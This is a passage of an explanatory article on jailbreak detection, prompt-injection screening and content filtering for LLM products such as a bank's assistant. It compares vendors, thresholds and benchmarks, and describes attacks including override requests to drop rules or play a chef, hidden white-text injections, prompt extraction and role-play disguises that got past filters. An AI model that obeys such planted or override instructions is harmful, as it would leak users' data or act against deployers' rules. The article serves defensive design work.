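# Jailbreak protection and input content filtering in deployed LLM applications

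## How a deployed LLM application handles a request

Jailbreak protection and input content filtering are automatic checks on the text that people send to a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies. Organisations add these checks when they build a product on an LLM, such as a bank's chat assistant. Jailbreak protection looks for attempts to get round the rules of the product or the model. Input content filtering looks for prompts on forbidden subjects, such as violence or hate, however they are worded. Both usually run in the software around the model.

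Three parties are involved in handling a request. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model. The deployer, here the bank, builds and runs the application. The user is the customer typing into the chat window. The companies' own terms differ. OpenAI calls its business customers "developers", and Anthropic calls its own "operators" in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), its statement of how it wants its models to behave. A cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon Web Services (AWS) often rents the bank access to the developer's model. The bank's provider is whichever company supplies it with the model.

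### From the question to the reply

Suppose a bank customer writes, "Why did you charge me £15 last Tuesday?" The bank's software adds other text to this message before sending it to the model. The system prompt comes first. It contains the bank's standing instructions, which might tell the model to discuss only the bank's products and to quote fees only from official documents. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The software may also search the bank's files for relevant passages, in this case the schedule of card fees, and include them.

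The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request that the software run another program. To explain the £15 charge, the model needs the customer's transaction list, so it calls the program that looks it up. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, the tool's result goes into the conversation as a new message and the software calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message that ends its turn. Here one round is enough, because the list shows a cash withdrawal abroad and the fee schedule gives the charge for it. The model writes a two-sentence explanation, which the software shows to the customer. The customer usually doesn't see the tool call or its result.

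Each message is labeled with its source, which determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the deployer's, then the user's. It calls a deployer's standing instructions, such as a bank's, a "developer message" and reserves "system message" for text that OpenAI adds itself. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If a transaction's reference field contained an order to the assistant, the model should treat it as information about the transaction rather than follow it.

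The model learns the ranking in training and may not always follow it. The bank's instructions, the customer's question and the pasted documents all reach the model as one long sequence of text fragments. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in a web page, document or tool result that the model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

### Four places to check the text

In the documentation for its Foundry platform, Microsoft lists four points where software can scan the text: user input, tool call, tool response and output.

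An input check screens the user's request, and it can enforce the scope of a product as well as guard against harm. In *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI gives the example of a customer-support assistant that refuses to help with maths homework. OpenAI recommends waiting for the check to finish before starting the model if starting it would be costly or risky, and running both at the same time if speed matters more. If they run at the same time, the model may already have done some work when the check finishes.

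Tool calls are riskiest when the tool can change something. Moving £5,000 to the wrong account does much more harm than looking up the wrong week's transactions. For sensitive actions, OpenAI describes a process in which the software pauses the run and records the proposed call, a person or a policy approves or rejects it, and the run resumes from where it stopped.

The tool returns a tool response, which a filter can scan for planted instructions. Text that the bank's own software inserts into the prompt does not pass through the tool call or the tool response, so a check on the prompt has to cover it. Microsoft advises deployers to label system, user and model text separately, because its checks perform better when they can tell them apart.

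The output check runs on the finished reply. It can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked harmless, but by then the bank has already paid for the answer. When several models pass work to one another, the checks may not cover all of them. In OpenAI's toolkit, the input check runs only for the first model and the output check only for the model that produces the final answer, so OpenAI advises putting validation next to any tool that has effects outside the conversation.

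### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these checks are classifiers. AWS describes a classifier as an algorithm that labels a model's inputs and outputs with a type of harm and a confidence level. It can be a general language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful, or a model trained only for this job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, considers the general model simpler to set up and the purpose-built one cheaper and faster when there are many messages to check.

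Either way, the classifier often gives the text *x* a score *s(x)* from 0 to 1. It flags *x* when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold that the deployer has chosen. A flag triggers an action, such as refusing the request. The Frontier Model Forum also lists altering the reply, ending the session and sending the text to a human reviewer. Software other than the classifier may have to carry out the action. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that Google's service returns a verdict and the calling software has to do the blocking. If a bank's software ignored the verdict, the attempt would be recorded but not blocked.

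A classifier can produce false positives, which are harmless texts that it flags, and false negatives, which are harmful texts that it misses. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. As an example, the same classifier could screen 10,000 messages to the bank's assistant, 50 of them harmful, at two different thresholds. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

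| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 45 | 35 |
| Harmful, missed (false negatives) | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless, flagged (false positives) | 300 | 50 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,650 | 9,900 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 90% of harmful messages (its recall) but also flags 300 ordinary questions. At 0.8, recall drops to 70% and false positives fall to 50, which is still most of the 85 flagged messages. This happens more because harmful messages are rare than because the classifier is weak, since at 0.8 it wrongly flags only about one in 200 harmless messages.

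Some false positives are hard to avoid at any threshold. For example, a customer who reports a blackmail threat will repeat its words, which can trigger the filter. AWS also says that the safety mechanisms of models and platforms cannot distinguish malice from legitimate work, such as a police analyst's review of threatening messages. The right threshold depends on whether false positives or missed detections do more harm. A bank might let some rude messages through to avoid blocking customers' questions, but accept far more false alarms on a tool that moves money.

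### Whose rules apply

A check enforces somebody's rule, and the bank's assistant answers to three sets of them.

The developer sets rules through safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and through a usage policy, which states what deployers and users may do with the model. The developer can cut off those who break the policy. The bank cannot change either set of rules, but it has considerable freedom within them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which no deployer or user can override, from defaults they can change, such as tone and format. The hard rules forbid helping someone make a bomb.

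The deployer adds limits on intended use. A bank, for example, may want an assistant that discusses accounts and cards but declines requests about poetry, politics or the merits of rival banks. It writes these limits into the system prompt and can add checks to enforce them. It can also change the limits quickly without the developer's permission, as long as they stay within the usage policy.

Both companies have to build their systems to comply with the law. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It therefore keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse material, even for customers to whom it has promised not to retain prompts or replies. Google Cloud filters references to such material, and its customers cannot switch that filter off. A bank also has its own legal duties, including duties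 over its customers' data.

These rules overlap only partly. A request for homework help breaks only the bank's rules. A request for a share tip may break the bank's rules and, depending on the country and the assistant's reply, financial law, even though the model isn't trained to refuse it. A request for help with laundering money breaks the developer's policy, the bank's rules and the law.

### What the provider runs underneath

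The bank's provider usually runs its own safeguards in addition to any the bank sets up. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. A few persistent customers could in principle cause the bank to lose its assistant. OpenAI therefore suggests that deployers attach a scrambled identifier for each user to every request, so that it can block that user rather than the whole organisation. As a milder step, OpenAI can hold back a reply while it runs a further check. It tells users that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean they have violated its policies.

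A provider can also alter the deployer's system prompt before the model receives it. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers that monitor conversations in real time. If one detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply.

More recently, providers have begun to look across many requests at once. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Detecting the pattern requires keeping the data, which many companies in regulated industries found difficult to accept. Anthropic worked with the security chiefs of the largest US banks, among others, to design a system that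 lets a bank keep the records in cloud storage it controls. Anthropic's automated systems scan the records and send any flags to the bank's own staff. OpenAI previewed a comparable arrangement in August 2026, under which OpenAI's staff would see the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation.

The bank still has to protect its own application. In *Prompt injection security*, AWS takes responsibility for the data centres and the model-hosting service but leaves secure application design, including defence against prompt injection, to the customer. The provider's monitoring looks mainly for breaches of the provider's own policy, so it isn't designed to catch an assistant meant for card queries that has started recommending shares.

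### Why check outside a model that already refuses

After its initial training, a model has broad abilities but does not reliably refuse any request. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers then train it to imitate examples of good replies, including refusals, and reward it for answers that human judges prefer. Increasingly, another AI system provides some of that feedback by applying written principles. The resulting model refuses many plainly harmful requests on its own, so it is not obvious why an application would also need a separate classifier.

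According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training methods change a model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying capabilities in place. A model that refuses a direct request may comply when a user rephrases it, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context. Further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens, can quickly undo the refusals altogether. Developers can patch each weakness as they find it, but if they make the model too cautious, it starts to decline legitimate medical questions.

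According to OpenAI, a model may not follow even a well-specified rule, because training cannot cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, OpenAI says, and then behave differently when circumstances change. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document that shapes its training.

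The bank also has a more practical reason to run checks outside the model. The developer trained the model on the developer's rules, not the bank's. The bank can state its rules in a system prompt, but it then relies on the same model to follow them. An outside classifier can enforce them separately, and the bank can adjust the classifier's threshold without retraining the model. The surrounding software may also have information that the model lacks. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, whereas the bank's records may show that the same account has triggered forty flags this week.

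The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that its detection models and prompt filters are not failsafe and produce both false positives and false negatives. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude, so a text that misleads the assistant may mislead the classifier too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past a general language model acting as a classifier by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, which is also one of the ways they get past safety training. A classifier therefore adds the most protection when it fails on different messages from the model it protects.

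## What separates jailbreak protection from input content filtering

Jailbreak protection checks what a user is trying to do, while content filtering checks what a text is about, so a message can pass one check and fail the other. A bank that installs only one of these controls therefore misses some messages that the other would catch.

The two judgements also need different information. The words of a threat are usually enough to identify it as violent, whoever wrote them. An attempt to change the model's rules is harder to recognise from the wording alone, because the deployer sets those rules with the same kind of sentence. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a system prompt that tells the model it is a banking assistant. A customer who tells the model it is now a professional chef uses almost the same words, but has no authority to change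 its role. When a deployer's software calls a model directly through AWS, it therefore has to mark which text came from the user; otherwise AWS does not filter prompt attacks.

### Four messages to a bank's assistant

Combining the two judgements gives four kinds of message.

| | No attempt to change the rules | Attempt to change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless subject | "Why did you charge me £15 last Tuesday?" Neither control should fire. | The customer tells the assistant to ignore its instructions, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. The jailbreak detector should fire. |
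| Forbidden subject | "How do I fake a payslip to get a bigger loan?" The content filter should fire. | The customer tells the assistant to drop its rules, then asks about the payslip. Both controls should fire. |

In AWS's example, a customer tells a bank's assistant to act as a chef and asks for a pizza recipe. The recipe contains nothing a content filter is meant to block, and it does the bank very little harm. But a customer who can replace the assistant's role may also be able to cancel its instruction to quote fees only from official documents.

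The payslip question involves no trickery, so a jailbreak detector has nothing to detect. The question fits the Misconduct category in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, which includes seeking information about committing crimes or defrauding a person or institution. When the customer adds an instruction to ignore the rules, either control can block the message, even if the other misses it.

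*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) sorts test prompts by whether they are direct or use a jailbreak technique, and by whether their content is benign, borderline or harmful. One borderline prompt asks where to get a free copy of Photoshop. The overall score excludes borderline prompts because their content is not clearly harmful. It also excludes benign requests in jailbreak wording, because the wording makes even a benign request ambiguous.

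AWS counts the chef's message, a harmless request in jailbreak wording, as an attack. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 filters, detectors and general language models, labels such requests benign because it is meant to measure harmful intent. By that standard, dedicated jailbreak detectors perform badly. The median detector flagged 50.4% of the harmless prompts, and Lakera Guard, a commercial product, flagged 81.9%. By AWS's standard, some of those false positives would be correct detections.

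Whether a detector should flag a harmless role-play request depends on the application. A company that runs a general-purpose assistant can reasonably let a user ask it to play a chef. A bank has more reason to object, since the request breaks its assistant's rules even if the answer harms nobody. Before relying on a detector's published false positive rate, a bank should therefore check whether the testers labelled such requests as attacks.

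### Topic rules for harmless, off-topic requests

Suppose the customer only asks for a pizza recipe. The request is harmless and doesn't try to override the assistant's instructions, so neither control should fire, but the bank still doesn't want its assistant to answer. To enforce that limit outside the model, the bank needs a third control, a topic rule, which checks messages against subjects the bank has chosen.

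AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. The bank gives the topic a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. It can add up to 30 topics. AWS tells deployers not to define a topic by exception, so the bank cannot deny everything except banking. It can deny cooking, politics and homework, but a question about gardening will still get through.

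NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* starts instead with a list of allowed topics. That suits a bank's narrow assistant better, because the bank doesn't have to predict every unrelated subject. However, the control will probably block some legitimate questions that the list's author did not think of. For example, a customer asking how to close a dead parent's account may seem to be asking about inheritance law.

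Microsoft's *Foundry Safety* describes custom categories, which a deployer trains by supplying examples of content to block. Google Cloud gives the example of a support bot that its owner has configured not to discuss competitors. AWS reserves denied topics for themes and directs deployers to catch a competitor's name with a word filter, which looks for exact matches.

A topic rule works much like a content filter, since both classify text by what it is about. The main difference is that the provider defines the filter's harm categories and can test them on behalf of many customers, whereas the bank writes its own topic definition and has to test it itself. If the bank forbids cooking as a topic, the rule should also catch the chef message, whether or not the jailbreak detector does. It would not catch the same trick used to get a more generous account of the bank's fees.

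### When the attacker is not the user

In all these examples the user wrote the offending text. Microsoft (2025) calls an attack direct when the attacker is the user. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user may have done nothing wrong.

The planted instructions may be invisible to the user, such as white text on the white background of a web page that the user has asked the assistant to summarise. Microsoft describes two main dangers: the model may send the user's data to the attacker, or it may use the user's permissions to take actions the user never intended. Many injected instructions do neither. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has consequences for security, since any text given to a model is meant to influence its answer.

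In the December 2024 Microsoft article *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, Ho considers indirect attacks riskier than the better-known direct ones because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. Microsoft also lists indirect injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

A content filter offers little protection against instructions planted in a document because the text can be ordinary. In an example from Microsoft, a document contains an instruction to post on the company's blog that its security has been breached. An employee could legitimately ask an assistant to publish the same sentence. The instruction is an attack because it comes from the document rather than from someone with the authority to instruct the assistant.

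The deployer should also respond differently in the two cases. The bank may reasonably restrict the account of a customer who repeatedly orders the assistant to drop its rules, but if a customer uploads a letter with hidden instructions from a fraudster, restricting the account would punish the victim.

### What each vendor means by its terms

The large cloud companies all recognise these differences, but they divide and name the attacks in different ways.

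| | User tries to evade safety training | User tries to override the deployer's instructions | Third party plants instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Outside its definition of a prompt attack, which covers only user prompts |
| Microsoft | User prompt attack | User prompt attack | Document attack |
| Google Cloud | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | No separate term |

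AWS adds another kind, prompt leakage, in which a user tries to extract the system prompt or other confidential settings. One of its examples is a polite request to see the assistant's instructions, with no attempt to change any rule. AWS detects prompt leakage only in the Standard tier of its service.

AWS puts all three kinds of attack in a single category, Prompt Attack. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists that category as a content filter, alongside Hate, Insults, Sexual, Violence and Misconduct. A bank's compliance officer who hears that "the content filters are on" therefore cannot tell whether the bank has jailbreak protection. If the bank has switched on only the five harm categories, the order to become a chef will get through.

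Microsoft separates its harm categories from its attack detectors, which makes its options clearer, but its names for the attacks are less consistent. It used to call the user prompt attacks category "Jailbreak risk detection", and its software still reports these attacks in a field labelled "jailbreak". The category covers attempts to get round either the system prompt or safety training, so a Microsoft log would record the chef message as a jailbreak. Under AWS's definitions, the same message is a prompt injection. A bank that uses both platforms therefore can't directly compare their jailbreak counts.

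Microsoft abbreviates direct attacks to UPIA and indirect attacks to XPIA. Its shield for direct attacks, listed with "jailbreak" in brackets, is on by default, while its shield for indirect attacks is off by default. A buyer who sees that jailbreak protection is on could wrongly conclude that it covers attacks in uploaded documents.

Google Cloud defines prompt injection as tricking a model into ignoring its usual instructions, revealing sensitive information or doing something it wasn't designed to do. It defines jailbreaking as bypassing the safety rules built into the model. Yet it detects both with one filter. The command in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* has one switch and one confidence level for both. A bank, for example, cannot use that setting to be strict about attempts to obtain dangerous answers but lenient about customers who ask the assistant to talk like a pirate.

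"Prompt injection" is probably the easiest of these terms to misread. In AWS's filter, it means a user overriding the deployer. A Microsoft guide to managing security uses it for any malicious input that manipulates the model or gets past its safety controls, which includes what AWS calls a jailbreak. A buyer who wants protection against planted instructions needs to ask whether a product scans documents and tool results, since listing "prompt injection" as a feature doesn't guarantee that it does.

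The word "topic" can be just as confusing. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* lists violent crimes, hate and self-harm as "unsafe topics", which other vendors would call content categories. Its custom topics are closer to the bank's ban on investment advice. NVIDIA's arrangement is simpler, with separate services for content safety, topic control and jailbreak detection.

### Where the distinction weakens

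People often use jailbreaks to get harmful answers. If a content filter can recognise a harmful request however it is worded, it will stop the jailbreak without detecting the manipulation.

Waibl and colleagues gave general language models a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not, without mentioning jailbreaks. On prompts in jailbreak form, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but also flagged most of the harmless prompts. On three of the four sets of jailbreak prompts, the median general model caught more than the median dedicated detector. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules, and these classifiers also focus on harm.

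*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a much simpler classifier, trained to separate harmful from harmless requests using a model's internal representation of the prompt. It performed well on direct requests and on requests that another AI system had reworded to get past safeguards. The tests also included harmful requests nested inside harmless-looking text, and the classifier missed some harmful requests overall.

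How far a content filter can replace a jailbreak detector depends on what it has learned to recognise. A filter trained mainly on abusive language will miss a calm request for something dangerous. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that jailbreaks often exploit how a model follows instructions and need not contain openly toxic wording. Even capable models struggle to recognise harmful requests in disguised text. When Waibl and colleagues drew the prompts as pictures made of keyboard characters, the median general model caught only 10.1% of the harmful ones.

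Harm filters also still miss many harmless overrides. On two sets of prompt injections, no general model asked only about harm caught more than 69.2%, while PIGuard, a detector designed for injections, caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. Waibl and colleagues note that an instruction written for injections might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result gives the bank good reason not to rely on a harm filter to keep the assistant in its role.

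Using a jailbreak detector as a content filter works much worse. In early 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues gave several products direct harmful requests in 11 categories. Protect AI's LLM Guard caught none in nine categories and 3.3% in each of the other two. Meta's Prompt Guard caught none in six categories and at most 20% in the rest. Both did well on some elaborate jailbreaks. The low scores don't mean the products are defective, since they are mainly built to find attacks. But a polite question about faking a payslip would probably pass, and a bank that relied on one of these products as its only safety filter might not notice.

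Some researchers count an input as a jailbreak only when both signals are present. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes JBShield, which looks inside the model for signs of toxic content and signs of manipulation and reports a jailbreak when it finds both. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) also requires an attempt to obtain harmful content, and has a separate test for text that redirects the model from its original task. Neither the chef nor the plain payslip question is a jailbreak under either definition, so a deployer would need other controls for both.

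The same disguise can get an attack past both jailbreak protection and input content filtering, so using both does not guarantee two independent chances to catch it. Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* tested 123 jailbreak prompts on three cloud platforms, with content filters and injection detection at their strictest settings. The tests finished before March 10, 2025, so the figures describe older versions of the products. On the two platforms with the fewest misses, 20 prompts got past the input checks, and 17 of those used role play. A fictional scene can make a harmful request look like part of a story and an order to break the rules look like a character's lines.

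## How input content filters score a prompt

A content filter gives a prompt a separate score for each forbidden category, and each category has its own threshold. A customer might write to a bank's assistant, "My ex says he'll break my arm if I don't send him £200. Can I stop the payment?" A filter might score this message 0.84 for violence and below 0.05 for hate, sexual content and self-harm (the figures are invented). If the threshold for violence is 0.8, the filter flags the message regardless of the other three scores.

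The filter often works with less information than the model does. Google Cloud scores each prompt without the earlier turns of the conversation and does not decode encoded text. If the customer's next message is "What if I break his first?", a filter of this kind can detect that the message is about breaking something, but not that it means an arm.

The software can then block, mask or log a flagged prompt. If it blocks the prompt, the model never receives it and the customer sees a prepared refusal. Masking removes only the offending part, such as a card number, and lets the rest through. This works for personal data but rarely for threats, which usually aren't confined to one removable string. Logging records the finding and lets the prompt continue. Google Cloud recommends starting with logging alone to see how many ordinary messages the filter would have blocked. For example, a bank might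 find that its violence filter mostly flags messages from frightened customers.

### The categories on three platforms

The three large cloud platforms have similar lists of harm categories, but their scales measure different things.

| | Harm categories | What the scale measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm | Severity: safe, low, medium or high |
| AWS | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Confidence, which the deployer acts on by setting a "filter strength" for each category |
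| Google Cloud | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material | Confidence: low, medium or high |

The differences between the lists matter to a bank. The earlier question about faking a payslip belongs in AWS's misconduct category. It may also fit Google Cloud's dangerous content category, which covers text that promotes or enables access to harmful goods, services and activities. None of the four categories in Microsoft's *Configure content filters* is about fraud, so a bank using only those four would rely on the model to refuse the question.

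Microsoft is the only one of the three to list self-harm separately. A bank whose customers include people in serious debt may want that category, though probably to refer them to a helpline rather than block them.

### Severity and confidence

Severity is how bad the content is, and confidence is the classifier's estimate of how likely the content is to belong to the category. One can be high when the other is low. A classifier could reasonably give "Charge me again and I'll come down there and slap someone" low severity and high confidence, because it is plainly a threat but a fairly mild one. It could also reasonably give "I know what time your branch manager walks to her car" high severity and low confidence, because the message may be a serious threat or an odd remark from a neighbour.

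A bank might want to block the remark about the car but let the message about the slap through to a member of staff. It can do that on a severity scale by setting the threshold at medium. It can't do that with a confidence threshold, because any setting low enough to catch the remark about the car will also catch the slap. The two scales rank the messages differently, so a bank that switches to a provider using the other scale can't convert its old threshold and has to choose a new one by running its own messages through the new filter.

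The setting names are easy to misread because "high" means different things across vendors. Microsoft's "high" setting blocks only the most severe content. Google Cloud's blocks only content that the classifier rates as very likely to be harmful, however mild. On AWS, a high filter strength is the strict setting. A severity level also doesn't indicate the classifier's confidence in that rating.

Google Cloud warns against using its lowest confidence setting for general harm categories, because it flags anything with even a slight sign of a violation and blocks a lot of harmless text. Google Cloud says the setting may suit jailbreak and prompt injection detection, where missing an attack may be more serious.

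### Word lists and personal data

Some checks, such as the exact-match word filters mentioned earlier, don't use a score. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes a ready-made profanity list that deployers can add their own terms to, and Microsoft has a similar built-in list. Word filters are predictable and take little compute, but they miss misspellings and flag a word regardless of context.

Detecting personal data takes a mixture of methods. A simple pattern can find a card number because the format is fixed, but a filter needs the surrounding sentence to tell whether "Jordan" is a customer or a country. AWS therefore combines a trained model that uses context with patterns the deployer can write, and it can block the text or mask the sensitive part. Google Cloud's basic setup finds items such as card and account numbers, but a deployer needs the advanced setup to redact them. Microsoft's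 filter for personal information applies only to the model's reply, so it won't stop a customer from sending a card number to the model.

If a bank's filter masks account numbers, the assistant can't look up the account a customer names when trying to trace a payment. Even when the filter keeps a card number from reaching the model, the bank could still end up with a copy of it in a log. AWS says that blocked content appears as plain text in its record of calls to the model if the deployer has turned that record on.

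### How developers build the classifiers

Most filters that go beyond word lists are small trained models, guard models or general LLMs acting as judges.

Developers make a small classifier by training a compact language model on texts labelled harmful or harmless. The model converts a text into a set of numbers, and a final layer converts those into one score per category. It doesn't generate text, so it is fast. Red Hat (2026), a software company, compared one such classifier with a set of hand-written patterns, testing them on prompt injections and jailbreaks rather than forbidden subjects. The patterns stopped 16.5% of the risky prompts and the classifier stopped 82.3%, while both let through about 97% of the harmless ones. The typical check took 14 milliseconds with the patterns and 45 with the classifier.

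Small classifiers tend to be good at detecting only one kind of harmful content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 freely available models on 79,331 English texts. EthicalEye, one of the smallest, caught 92.3% of profanity, more than any other model, but only 18.6% of violent content. Someone who tested it only on profanity would not discover that it filters violence poorly.

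A guard model is an LLM further trained to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reads a prompt or a reply and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with any categories violated (*Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, 2026). *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US bank Capital One, objects that such models' categories are fixed during training, while a company's rules may change at any time. Newer guard models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, instead read a written policy along with each text, so a company can change what they look for by editing the policy.

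An LLM judge is a general model that receives the policy in its prompt and decides whether a text breaks it. Spring (2026), a maker of Java programming tools, prefers a general model when the decision needs outside knowledge, reasoning or a written explanation. The judge answers with a word, but software can often turn that answer into a score. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asks a model to choose A (flag) or B (don't flag) and reads the probability the model gave each letter. If A had 0.6 and B had 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score would be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

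A fourth kind, the typed decision model, has spread quickly since TypeSafe released a commercial one called Jev on September 15, 2026. The deployer sends a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists later releases by Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release. It found the clearest gains in speed and cost, and no sign that the new format was more accurate than reading the same kind of probabilities from an ordinary LLM.

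### Accuracy, speed and cost

Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran guard models and general LLMs on the same four Nvidia A100 graphics processors. They used five publicly available safety tests and a sixth made of policies that were not in the training data for their own model, AdaGuard. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct). The table shows some of their results.

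| Model | Type | F1, average of public tests | F1, new policies | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard, fixed categories | 74.8 | 73.7 | 0.83 s |
| WildGuard | Guard, fixed categories | 78.9 | 77.5 | 1.44 s |
| DynaGuard, no reasoning | Guard, written policy | 84.0 | 79.6 | 2.34 s |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | Guard, written policy | 89.8 | 86.6 | 2.64 s |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | General LLM | 90.6 | 88.8 | 3.91 s |
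| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | Guard, written policy | 90.8 | 88.2 | 7.45 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, low reasoning | Guard, written policy | 91.2 | 86.7 | 8.12 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, high reasoning | Guard, written policy | 82.8 | 77.7 | 62.97 s |

The models that read a written policy were more accurate than the two with fixed categories, but slower. More reasoning didn't reliably help. gpt-oss-safeguard took over a minute per text at its highest reasoning setting and did worse than at its lowest. AdaGuard decides for each policy whether the case is hard enough to reason about. This cut its average time by about a third compared with always reasoning, without losing accuracy on these tests. Capital One built AdaGuard and chose the comparison, so AdaGuard's good results are somewhat weaker evidence than the general pattern. An eight-second check is hard to fit into a live chat unless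 it runs alongside the model.

Harsh and colleagues got a very different result for gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 75% of the harmful texts in their test. Much of the difference probably comes from how they defined harmful. About 85% of their texts came from a collection that an automatic tool had scored for toxicity, and they labelled a text harmful if its score exceeded 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of the samples would have counted as harmful, and with 0.7 only 24.5%. A model designed to detect dangerous requests can score badly on a test full of rude sentences and still be useful to a bank.

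Qwen Guard, from Alibaba, came first in that test with a recall of 84.0%, but its rank depended on a labelling choice. The model labels prompts as safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have fallen to 46.8% and the model would have come tenth, although its precision would have risen from 68.8% to 89.1%. Either reading is valid, but Qwen Guard's first place applies only to deployments that also flag "controversial" prompts.

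Averages also don't show whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or missed harmful content. Hu gave models about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. Llama 3.1 (8B), a general model, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 (7B) flagged 10% and missed 54%. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 mini flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. The dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories their makers say they cover.

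Prices vary more than accuracy does. Tang and Zheng give Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a text fragment of about four characters), so screening a million prompts of 500 tokens each costs $21. Jev's maker reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. An independent study that Spring cites put Jev within three points of a leading chat model, for less than 1% of the cost, on tasks where the text contained everything needed for the decision, but Jev fell behind on mathematics, code and logic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports a hate speech evaluation in which the best hosted decision model came within 1.6 F1 points of the best commercial LLM on one test, at about 97% lower cost. A bank could therefore afford to check every message with such a model and use a slower judge only for the doubtful ones.

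### What a score of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the text is harmful only if the classifier is calibrated. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) explains that when a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them should be right. The paper adds that calibration depends on the data as well as the model, so scores that are accurate for social media posts may not be accurate for messages to a bank.

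All six general LLMs in Hu's main test were overconfident. A standard correction, temperature scaling, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds that a text is harmful by a constant fitted on labelled examples. For instance, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With a constant of 2, the odds become 3 to 1 (the square root of 9) and the score becomes 0.75.

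The correction never moves a score across 0.5, so at that threshold the filter flags the same texts as before. But at a threshold of 0.8, the text in the example would now pass. A bank that recalibrates its filter has to set its threshold again.

Husain and Saha have noticed people using 0.5 as the threshold for decision models without checking whether it suits their task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), which covers 37 datasets, found that Jev's yes-or-no probabilities need a threshold chosen for each application. Tuning the threshold on a small set of labelled examples recovered much of the accuracy lost with the default. A bank might have staff label a few hundred real messages, which is less work than building a classifier.

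### Why most alarms can be false

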